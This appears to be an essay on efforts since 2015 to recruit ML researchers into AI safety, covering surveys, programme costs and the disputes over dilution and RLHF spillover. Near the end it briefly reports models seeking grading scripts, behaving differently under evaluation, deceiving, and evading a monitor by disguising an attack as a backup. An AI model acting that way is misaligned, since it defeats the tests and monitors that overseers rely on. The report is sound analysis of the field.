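Readers liked essays by Jacob Steinhardt most. They liked a talk by Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI least, and an article by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment might be hard did only slightly better. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. Effective altruists tended to like Carlsmith's and Cotra's pieces, so recruiters who relied on their own taste would have chosen the material these readers liked least.

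This result only weakly supports the premise that researchers listen to people they respect. Readers knew who had written each text, so the study can't separate the effect of Steinhardt's reputation from that of his style. A talk by Gates, who was not a well-known ML researcher, came second, and Christiano's talk did worse although he had helped to invent RLHF. Everyone also had the same suggested reading order, which might have affected the ratings. And the study measured what people liked, which may differ from what would make them change research topic.

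A commenter on the study made the more basic objection that it seemed to assume the arguments were right and needed only better presentation, when knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons for different priorities. The second premise for conversion rests on the same assumption. If a researcher has understood the case for working on AI risk and rejected it, more teaching won't necessarily help.

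### How people already in the field got there

Open Philanthropy studied people who had already been persuaded. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) covers 217 people, most of whom did or were interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future. This work included biosecurity, policy and running effective altruist organisations as well as AI safety. About 39% had or were working towards a doctorate, and 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

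Open Philanthropy and its advisers chose 242 people to invite, looking for those likely to do an unusual amount of good. Of these, 90% took part, and each received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

Open Philanthropy reports that the median respondent to its survey of people familiar with effective altruism first heard of it or related ideas at age 20, in 2015. So most became concerned before or during their training. This fits the retraining argument, but such a survey was unlikely to find many senior ML professors who converted late.

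The survey is more useful on what influenced people. Respondents were asked to name the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose sorted the answers that named something specific in or near effective altruism. Organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, individual people 30%, books and other content 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%. Most of these influences probably dated from 2015 to 2018, when the recruitment programmes were starting.

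A few eminent converts do not seem to have brought in many of the survey's respondents. About 36% first encountered the ideas through someone they knew, but no one person introduced more than two of them. The writers who ranked alongside whole organisations were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer, none of whom was an ML researcher. A sceptical ML professor might still pay more attention to another professor, but the survey can't show whether this is so, because it left out people who had never become interested and people who had lost interest.

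The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. It suggested mostly ignoring its own ranking, since it had run the survey and could see who had given each answer. OpenAI scored well partly because its employees rated it highly, and because Open Philanthropy gave extra weight to people whose careers it considered especially valuable.

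### What the programmes cost

The table compares the main programmes of 2015 to 2019 and, where possible, gives the average cost per person or project. For example, Open Philanthropy's $1,245,000 for the seven fellows of 2018 comes to about $178,000 each.

| Programme | People selected | What they received | Cost | Immediate yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI grants, 2015 | Researchers with a suitable project | Up to three years of project money | About $176,000 per project | 37 projects, 13 of them clearly promising in Open Philanthropy's view |
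| Conference workshops, 2016–2019 | Authors of short papers | An audience and usually a minor publication | Not published | 29 papers at NIPS in 2016; 35 at ICLR in 2019, five on long-term safety |
| Laboratory safety teams | People with strong ML or programming skills and an interest in safety | A salary, computing power and colleagues | Roughly $300,000 per researcher per year | About six people at OpenAI by November 2018 |
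| CHAI | Mostly doctoral students | Supervision, funding and colleagues | About $1.1 million a year from the founding grant, for the whole centre | Roughly 25 PhD students by 2020 |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2018 | Excellent PhD students interested in AI's long-term effects | Stipend, tuition and expenses | About $178,000 per fellow | Seven fellows, none with a clear safety topic |
| Open Philanthropy fellowship, 2019 | As in 2018 | As in 2018 | About $291,000 per fellow | Eight fellows, one with a clear safety topic |
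| Open Philanthropy scholarships, 2018 | Students who already shared the funder's aims | Two years of fees and living costs | About $80,000 per student | Two students |
| MIRI internships, 2018 | Mathematicians and engineers | About two and a half months of paid work | About $19,000 per intern | Nine interns, three of whom MIRI wanted to hire |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists, 2018 | Mostly programmers | Four or so days of classes and discussion | Not published | One hire and four internships from eight workshops |
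| MIRI retraining grants, 2018 | People with very strong technical skills | Time to study | About $27,000 per person | Two grants; one recipient joined the Partnership on AI |
| 80,000 Hours guide, 2018 | Any reader who could program | Advice | At least 200 hours of the reader's own time | Not counted |

One 2018 fellow cost as much as six or seven retraining grants, but this doesn't make retraining better value, because fellowships lasted longer. A retraining grant paid for three to six months, at $4,500 to $9,000 a month. If the 2018 fellows each had five full years of support, they cost about $3,000 a month. Several were partway through their doctorates, so the true figure was higher, and probably not far from the monthly cost of a retrained engineer.

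The table doesn't include the salary an employer has to pay a retrained engineer every year, or the time staff spent persuading professors. Karnofsky considered staff time scarcer than money. An FLI project and a 2018 fellow cost almost the same, but FLI was adding to the budget of a research group that a university already supported, while Open Philanthropy was paying most of one student's costs.

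Even perfect financial accounts wouldn't show the cost of an additional safety researcher. If a programme costs *c* per recipient, a share *p₁* of recipients end up in safety research, and a share *p₀* would have done so without it, each additional researcher costs *c* / (*p₁* − *p₀*).

Invented shares can illustrate how much the formula's result depends on *p₀*, the share of recipients who would have gone into safety anyway. If half of those who received $27,000 for retraining went into safety, and 40% would have done so anyway, each additional researcher cost $270,000. If 20% of the fellows went into safety, and 10% would have done so anyway, each additional researcher cost about $1.8 million. But if *p₀* for retraining was 49% instead of 40%, each additional researcher from retraining cost $2.7 million, which makes the fellowship cheaper. Two retraining grants are too few to distinguish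 40% from 49%, and nobody measured *p₀* for any programme in the table.

### Which incentives worked

Moral concern has the strongest record of drawing researchers into AI safety and keeping them there. Most founding members of the laboratory teams were concerned before they were hired, as were several of the Berkeley students who stayed in safety research. Concern also gives people a reason to continue when another subject would pay better or produce more papers. But the programmes mostly found people who were already concerned, and seldom persuaded others.

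Colleagues come next, especially supervisors, as the cases of Hadfield-Menell and Shah show. In Open Philanthropy's survey, respondents gave individual people about twice as much credit as everything they had read or watched.

Tractable problems mattered most to researchers who were curious but uncommitted. Those Gates met wanted to know which alignment problems were close to their existing work and skills. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had offered such problems. But someone can solve one, publish a paper, and return to their old subject without becoming a safety researcher.

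Being able to publish probably did more to keep people in safety research than to attract them to it. A student who couldn't publish on safety would have had to leave the subject or give up hope of an academic job.

Money bought people time but was poor at changing their interests. Ziegler could retrain because he could afford to stop working, and Open Philanthropy thought that at least nine of FLI's projects would probably not have happened without the grants. But five years of unconditional funding apparently did little to change what Gomez or Brown studied. Computing power ranks last because there is no case in which it persuaded someone who wasn't already interested, and it mainly affected where interested people could run their experiments.

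This ranking is a judgement based on a small number of cases, and a different goal would change it. For example, a funder who wanted more robustness papers would put money and publications near the top.

### Hinton and Bengio

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected people in ML, publicly changed their minds about the dangers of AI without having gone through any of these programmes. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google that May and warned that AI might escape human control. Bengio also began to warn of catastrophe and turned his research towards safety. Both said they changed their minds mainly because AI had improved so fast, above all the language models behind ChatGPT.

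This suggests that progress in AI persuaded researchers whom eight years of recruiting had not. That fits the earlier evidence well. In 2016 most respondents thought that safety work could wait, and a working system is better evidence against that view than an essay is. Gates found that researchers rarely worried about AI risk unless they expected AGI eventually. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how survey participants saw progress towards human-level AI.

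But LeCun saw the same progress and remained sceptical, so progress alone isn't enough. It isn't obvious that a powerful system is dangerous, so someone has to make the argument, as Bostrom, Russell and others had been doing for years. Hinton and Bengio also had less to lose than a doctoral student, because nobody was going to deny them a job for holding an eccentric opinion.

It is hard to tell from their change of view whether other researchers follow people they respect. Anyone who became concerned after 2023 had seen both their warnings and the new models, and either could have persuaded them.

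Bengio at least shows what a convert can contribute. At a workshop in December 2025 he presented a plan for "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what will happen without having goals of its own. FAR AI (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, reports that his method would mark verified facts in the training data differently from things people have merely claimed, so that the system could learn what is true separately from what people tend to say. Bengio argued that such a system would be unlikely to develop dangerous goals by accident. Few people who started from concern alone could have proposed a new way to train AI and expected the field to listen.

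### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Most fellowships now select people who are already concerned, as FLI's PhD fellowship did until it stopped taking applications. Programmes for newcomers, such as MATS, do much the same. Many participants have some technical training, so the programmes teach them how to do safety research as much as ML.

Gates tried to continue converting established researchers by founding Arkose, a nonprofit that offered individual calls to experienced ML professionals. Arkose spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and reported that 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. That percentage probably leaves out people who didn't return the feedback form. In an earlier fundraising appeal, Arkose said that 52% had completed the form and 79% of those had reported a speed-up, which is about 41% of everyone it had called.

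Arkose put the cost at about $1,000 a call in its application on Manifund, a website where projects seek funding. That is much less than a fellowship costs, but Arkose was also aiming for less. It considered getting a senior researcher, such as a professor, involved one to three months sooner a great outcome. Arkose applied to all the major funders in its field, which gave little or no explanation for turning it down, and it closed for lack of money. Arkose guessed that they might have worried about clumsy outreach putting senior researchers off, the same danger Karnofsky had seen in promoting the subject badly.

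Workshops are the main remaining way to convert established researchers. The San Diego meeting where Bengio spoke was held on 1 and 2 December 2025, just before NeurIPS, and drew more than 300 researchers. Like the 2016 workshops, it was easy to attend for people already travelling to a major ML conference. The speakers included safety researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as researchers from universities and Meta who discussed security, privacy and faulty benchmarks.

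The organisers could also offer evidence from existing systems, which Gates's readers had found lacking in 2022. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described models that search for the grading script during a test and change their answers when they detect an evaluation. Asa Cooper Stickland of Britain's AI Security Institute tested monitoring methods against a model trying to evade them, and the model still succeeded in 6% of attempts, sometimes by disguising an attack as a security backup. In 2016 Amodei had little such evidence beyond a video-game boat that went round in circles.

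FAR AI does not say how many of the 300 were new to safety research. If most already worked on it, the meeting mainly kept existing researchers in touch, as MIRI and FHI's colloquium had done in 2016.

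## Wide appeal and the focus on catastrophic risk

The San Diego workshop mixed reliability research with work on catastrophic risk, as organisers had done since 2016 to attract ML researchers. Critics make two complaints about this approach. The first, dilution, is that recruiters stretched "AI safety" to cover reliability research with little bearing on catastrophic risk. The second, spillover, is that people and methods brought in to improve safety made AI more powerful.

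The concern that safety research has been diluted and the concern that it speeds up capabilities research require different evidence, though people often confuse them. Diluted research may be harmless, because the complaint is only that it does nothing about catastrophe. A method that directly addresses alignment can still speed up capabilities research, as critics say of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

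### Yudkowsky's complaint

MIRI's co-founder, Yudkowsky (2022), made the dilution charge most bluntly. In *AGI ruin*, after listing his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, he wrote that almost all the people trying to prevent this worked on problems "on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success". He argued that people who can get funding that way have little reason to try a harder problem and fail. He also thought the field could not recognise real progress, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

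Yudkowsky had told a group of invited researchers much the same in September 2021, with a few exceptions. He said Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though he thought they were all wrong. He thought Olah's work on seeing inside neural networks was on a path to something important, but would achieve far too little, far too late. One participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that the participant probably expected to have more time and an easier problem.

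In a revised version on MIRI's website, he argues that the hardest problems don't arise in the same way for people who want today's systems to work, or today's robotic cars not to run anyone over. Unlike a car, a system that understands its situation might have reason to hide its faults from its testers. If he is right, years of practice on ordinary reliability would not prepare researchers for the most important failures.

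Yudkowsky was also pessimistic about conversion. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that he had trouble feeling hopeful about people who had waited for somebody else to persuade them. He also thought that paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each would fail, because neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment research from bad. He conceded that very talented people who were genuinely interested and had done the reading had a better chance, especially in their twenties. Dewey hoped to find students close to this description.

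His explanation of how incentives shape the field is plausible, and it fits the mix of papers at the 2019 ICLR workshop. His claim that the field makes no real progress is much harder to check. He believed that funders couldn't judge the work without him, so anyone who doubts his judgement has no other way to test the claim.

### What doctoral funding rewards

One critic in an online debate about PhD funding made a related objection, arguing that a student looking for new approaches to alignment would have to ignore the opinions of the people around them who decide whether they graduate. FLI's fellowship accepts only work on existential safety and asks for a supervisor who will confirm their support for such work. The critic thought professors had an incentive to promise this support whether or not they meant it. The critic knew the work of about a dozen professors on FLI's list at least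 slightly, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work.

FLI also asked applicants for a technical specification of their research. The critic objected that nobody can specify an idea they haven't had yet, and wanted funders to say openly that journals, conferences and professors could not judge success. Another participant doubted that ML departments were the right place, and thought a mathematics PhD might occasionally be better.

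Defenders of the PhD replied that a student with guaranteed funding and a hands-off supervisor has three to five years to work on almost anything, which is long enough to try two or more risky ideas. This is a good reply if such supervisors are easy to find, but the figure of one or two in a dozen was only a guess. The objection to the PhD applies to strict and loose fellowships alike. Open Philanthropy's broad mandate meant its fellows didn't have to follow their funder's preferences, but they still had to satisfy reviewers.

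### Critch's ranking

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch of Berkeley tried to identify which subjects were worth a researcher's time. He gave each of ten areas a score out of ten for how much new work in it would help prevent human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. He also scored how neglected each area was and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030. He called all the scores entirely subjective.

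| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness when conditions change | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
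| Interaction between people and robots | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's score of 1 for robustness supports the dilution charge, since robustness was a mainstay of the safety workshops. He reasoned that technology companies will pay for this research themselves because they can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change. But he also gave a 1 to preference learning, which includes RLHF and much of the work of Russell's students, and only a 3 to MIRI's speciality. He gave a 6 to fairness, which few people worried about extinction regarded as their subject. A funder who followed Critch's scores would therefore drop much of the work that alignment researchers considered central, as well as much of what they considered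 diluted.

This is because he was worried about a different danger, that a society full of AI systems could become too fast and complicated for people to govern, even if each system did what its user wanted. Governments are reluctant to demand what companies call impossible, so researchers who show that a system can be fair or open to inspection make it easier to require this by law.

In a comment, Christiano questioned the low score for robustness. If companies release a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level, better methods lead to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Christiano thought that companies probably weigh several qualities, and might release a system once the sum of its reliability and speed reaches some level. Better methods would then make released systems more reliable, though slower. Critch answered that reliability matters so much more than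 anything else that he could treat it as the only factor.

One later case supports Christiano's view. In early 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, that was hostile to some users. Microsoft was in a hurry and was evidently willing to accept less reliability.

Christiano also defended alignment research more generally. If developers can control what their systems try to do, the systems are less likely to do something that nobody wants. So how diluted a subject looks depends partly on which catastrophe one expects. Filan, the former Berkeley student, objected instead that many demands for accountability would be unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies influence the rules to keep out competitors. If he is right, research that makes such demands easier to meet may not deserve a high score either.

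### The case for mainstream research

Dan Hendrycks, another Berkeley doctoral student, defended work within mainstream ML. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts, Hendrycks and Woodside (2022) argued that safety includes many technical problems of the kind the ML community is unusually good at solving. They thought that research of MIRI's kind could not absorb many newcomers, and that safety research that also advanced capabilities could, but would be dangerous if many people did it. They therefore wanted research that a large community could pursue without making AI more powerful, along with better incentives and a better safety culture. They offered this as an addition to existing approaches.

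For Hendrycks and Woodside, safety included honesty, transparency, detecting unusual inputs and training systems not to seek power, but not privacy or the mathematics of optimisation. They objected to dismissing research on the grounds that it would fail for an arbitrarily powerful AI. They thought this reasoning ruled out valuable work and favoured problems on which people make little progress. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a powerful AI is exactly the case in which people need a remedy to work.

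Hendrycks had already tried the broad approach in 2021, when he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Nicholas Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to the fifth post in the series, *Unsolved Problems* was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post presented many of the same problems as ways of reducing that risk.

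This differs from relabelling by grantees, because Hendrycks chose the problems with existential risk in mind and left part of that reason out of the academic paper. But someone who read only that paper could easily choose the version of a problem that was easiest to publish over the one that mattered most for advanced AI.

Another reply to the dilution charge is that reliability methods may carry over to advanced AI. Christiano pointed out that robustness research is basically about whether a system will keep a property that people could test only during training. He thought many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour its developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. Better robustness methods would help with such failures, but not with behaviour that looks good to the people testing it.

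The recruiters' most important reply is that respectability may also bring in people who later focus on catastrophic risk, but there is little evidence for this. Hadfield-Menell is not an example, because he took up safety after his supervisor talked to him about existential risk, not through a milder version of the subject. Open Philanthropy's early fellows would be a good test, but most of them have not been traced.

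A narrow field also makes mistakes that no outsider corrects. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, complained that the safety community took weak arguments too seriously. He thought Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated without much experience of getting such things to work. MIRI made mistakes harder to correct by choosing not to do outreach and to keep most of its results private, because outsiders could not criticise work they had not seen. But outsiders can correct only the mistakes they understand, and ML reviewers may have no opinion on whether a proof about image classifiers will matter for a superintelligence.

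### Human feedback as a test of spillover

RLHF is the best test of the spillover criticism because safety researchers developed it early and companies came to depend on it. After the 2017 paper on human preferences, Irving led a larger team at OpenAI that applied the method to language models and completed its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team. Some of its members went on to use the method in products, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

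Christiano defended the work in January 2023. He recalled that before 2017, most ML researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the method's deeper problems. He argued that someone had to build the simple version before anyone could study how it failed, and that more ambitious proposals depended on it, such as having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

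Christiano estimated that RLHF had sped up AI only slightly. He thought that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he might have brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

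The strongest criticism came in comments under the post, apparently from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. It amounts to this argument:

1. RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model.
2. ChatGPT's success set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and did as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment.
3. Nobody else would have developed the method as soon.
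4. Faster progress and more competitors make a catastrophe more likely.

Christiano rejected the claim about GPT-3. OpenAI had improved the underlying model, and ChatGPT was also easy for the public to use. He thought that training it on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* compared an earlier version of OpenAI's model, which learned from good examples, with a later one that also used RLHF. Christiano thought the differences were real but modest. One person who had tried the earlier model found ChatGPT much better at dialogue, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

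Habryka later pointed to Sydney, which Microsoft seemed to have trained without RLHF and which he considered unfit to sell. If he was right about the training, RLHF mattered a good deal for making a product that a cautious company could offer to the public. But his claim about the training was based on another commenter's guess, and people were trying to provoke Sydney through its search results, which ChatGPT didn't have at the time.

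Habryka and Christiano narrowed their disagreement about investment. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5%. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition, and said he would probably accept this figure for ChatGPT as a whole. He still thought much of the money would have arrived anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

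They disagreed more about who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that when ChatGPT came out, the only other capabilities lab with its own version was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. Christiano answered that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have done this or something equally good without him. But Schulman was also interested in safety, and Habryka thought safety researchers could have talked him out of it. Both examples come from one small circle, so neither shows what an ordinary company would have done.

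A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that Christiano's work made no difference if somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm otherwise. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that one has to compare the harm with the benefits. This is right, but it means defenders have to count the harms of earlier development the same way they count its benefits. If Christiano brought RLHF forward by a year, he gave safety researchers an extra year to study its flaws and companies an extra year to sell it.

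Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most investment does. He also worried that competition between Microsoft and Google would make regulation harder. Christiano expected much of the lost time to be regained. He thought that most useful safety research would happen when systems were close to being dangerous, and that holding them back now could lead to faster and more abrupt progress later.

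Safety researchers may have helped to speed up ChatGPT, but neither estimate includes its effect on Hinton and Bengio. No recruitment programme had reached either of them, and they changed their minds mainly because of systems like ChatGPT.

Whether a delay of a few weeks was worth it depends on what RLHF contributed to safety. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that the method rewards whatever people find convincing, whether or not it is true. In an early example, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object. Christiano knew about this weakness and wanted people to study it. He admitted that if the whole approach could not work, that would be a powerful argument against having spent time on it.

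He made two other concessions. The methods he had hoped to build on top of RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so he could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He also thought the strongest criticism of his work was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. That criticism would apply to the laboratories' whole strategy of working on safety at the forefront of AI, rather than to RLHF alone.

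A strict reading of Hendrycks and Woodside's rule against advancing capabilities might have excluded RLHF. Christiano thought a community that avoided everything useful would never learn to turn its ideas into working systems. A rule that allows small capability gains for large safety benefits would be more sensible, but researchers who want to publish can usually claim a large safety benefit.

### What evidence would settle the charge of dilution

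Breadth is harmful if it takes money, jobs or attention from research on catastrophic risk. It is useful if it adds people or methods that this research later needs. Four kinds of evidence would help to tell them apart:

- whether companies or ordinary science funders would have paid for the work anyway;
- whether researchers studying dangerous behaviour in advanced systems later use the methods, and don't just cite them;
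- whether the people who did the work moved closer to catastrophic risk than similar researchers did;
- whether the amount of research on catastrophic risk rose or fell.

The amount of work on long-term safety matters more than its share of the total. Five papers on long-term safety out of 35 is better than three out of three, provided the other 30 did not draw anyone away from the subject.

Most of this evidence weighs against funding research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. The subject was already popular, and companies had their own reasons to study it. It accounted for 14 of the papers at the ICLR workshop. Olsson worked on adversarial examples and later joined Anthropic, but she already wanted to work on safety. Some of the methods do apply to safety research. Christiano's list of promising ways to improve RLHF included training systems on inputs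 designed to make them fail. A funder could reasonably have supported that part of the subject, but funding work on adversarial examples in general probably added little to research on catastrophic risk.

Interpretability does much better, although it was also respectable ML and accounted for five of the workshop's papers. Critch gave it 8 for helpfulness and considered it highly neglected in 2015. Even Yudkowsky made an exception for Olah. OpenAI stopped most of this research when Olah left, which suggests that it depended on a few committed people and that the company would not have funded it without them. Researchers at Anthropic now look for signs of deception inside models, applying the methods to the problem that worried the critics.

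Yudkowsky still doubts that interpretability will be enough, because finding out that a system is planning to harm people doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. If developers train a system until the warning signs disappear, they may only teach it to hide them. Critch expected interpretability to be much less neglected by 2030, as companies found commercial uses for it. Safety funders would then have to be more selective to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway.

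### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has not withdrawn his complaint. The revised list on MIRI's website, last updated in May 2025, still describes the field as making no real progress. It leaves out his remarks about geniuses and late converts, but the list was shortened, so he may not have changed his mind about them. LessWrong published a re-evaluation of the original list in April 2026.

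Funders have moved some way towards the critics' position. FLI's fellowship and Open Philanthropy's last call for fellows were both stricter about catastrophic risk than the 2018 fellowship. FLI's donation rule for fellows who join certain AI companies also addresses the danger of spillover.

Changes in AI systems have also changed which problems count as mainstream. In 2019 a researcher could study robustness for years without encountering a model that tried to deceive anyone. By December 2025, speakers such as Hobbhahn had examples of deception from existing models. Hendrycks and Woodside's side can argue that ML researchers can measure this problem and work on it. Yudkowsky's side can reply that these examples include only the deception researchers detected, and that they may have missed other cases.
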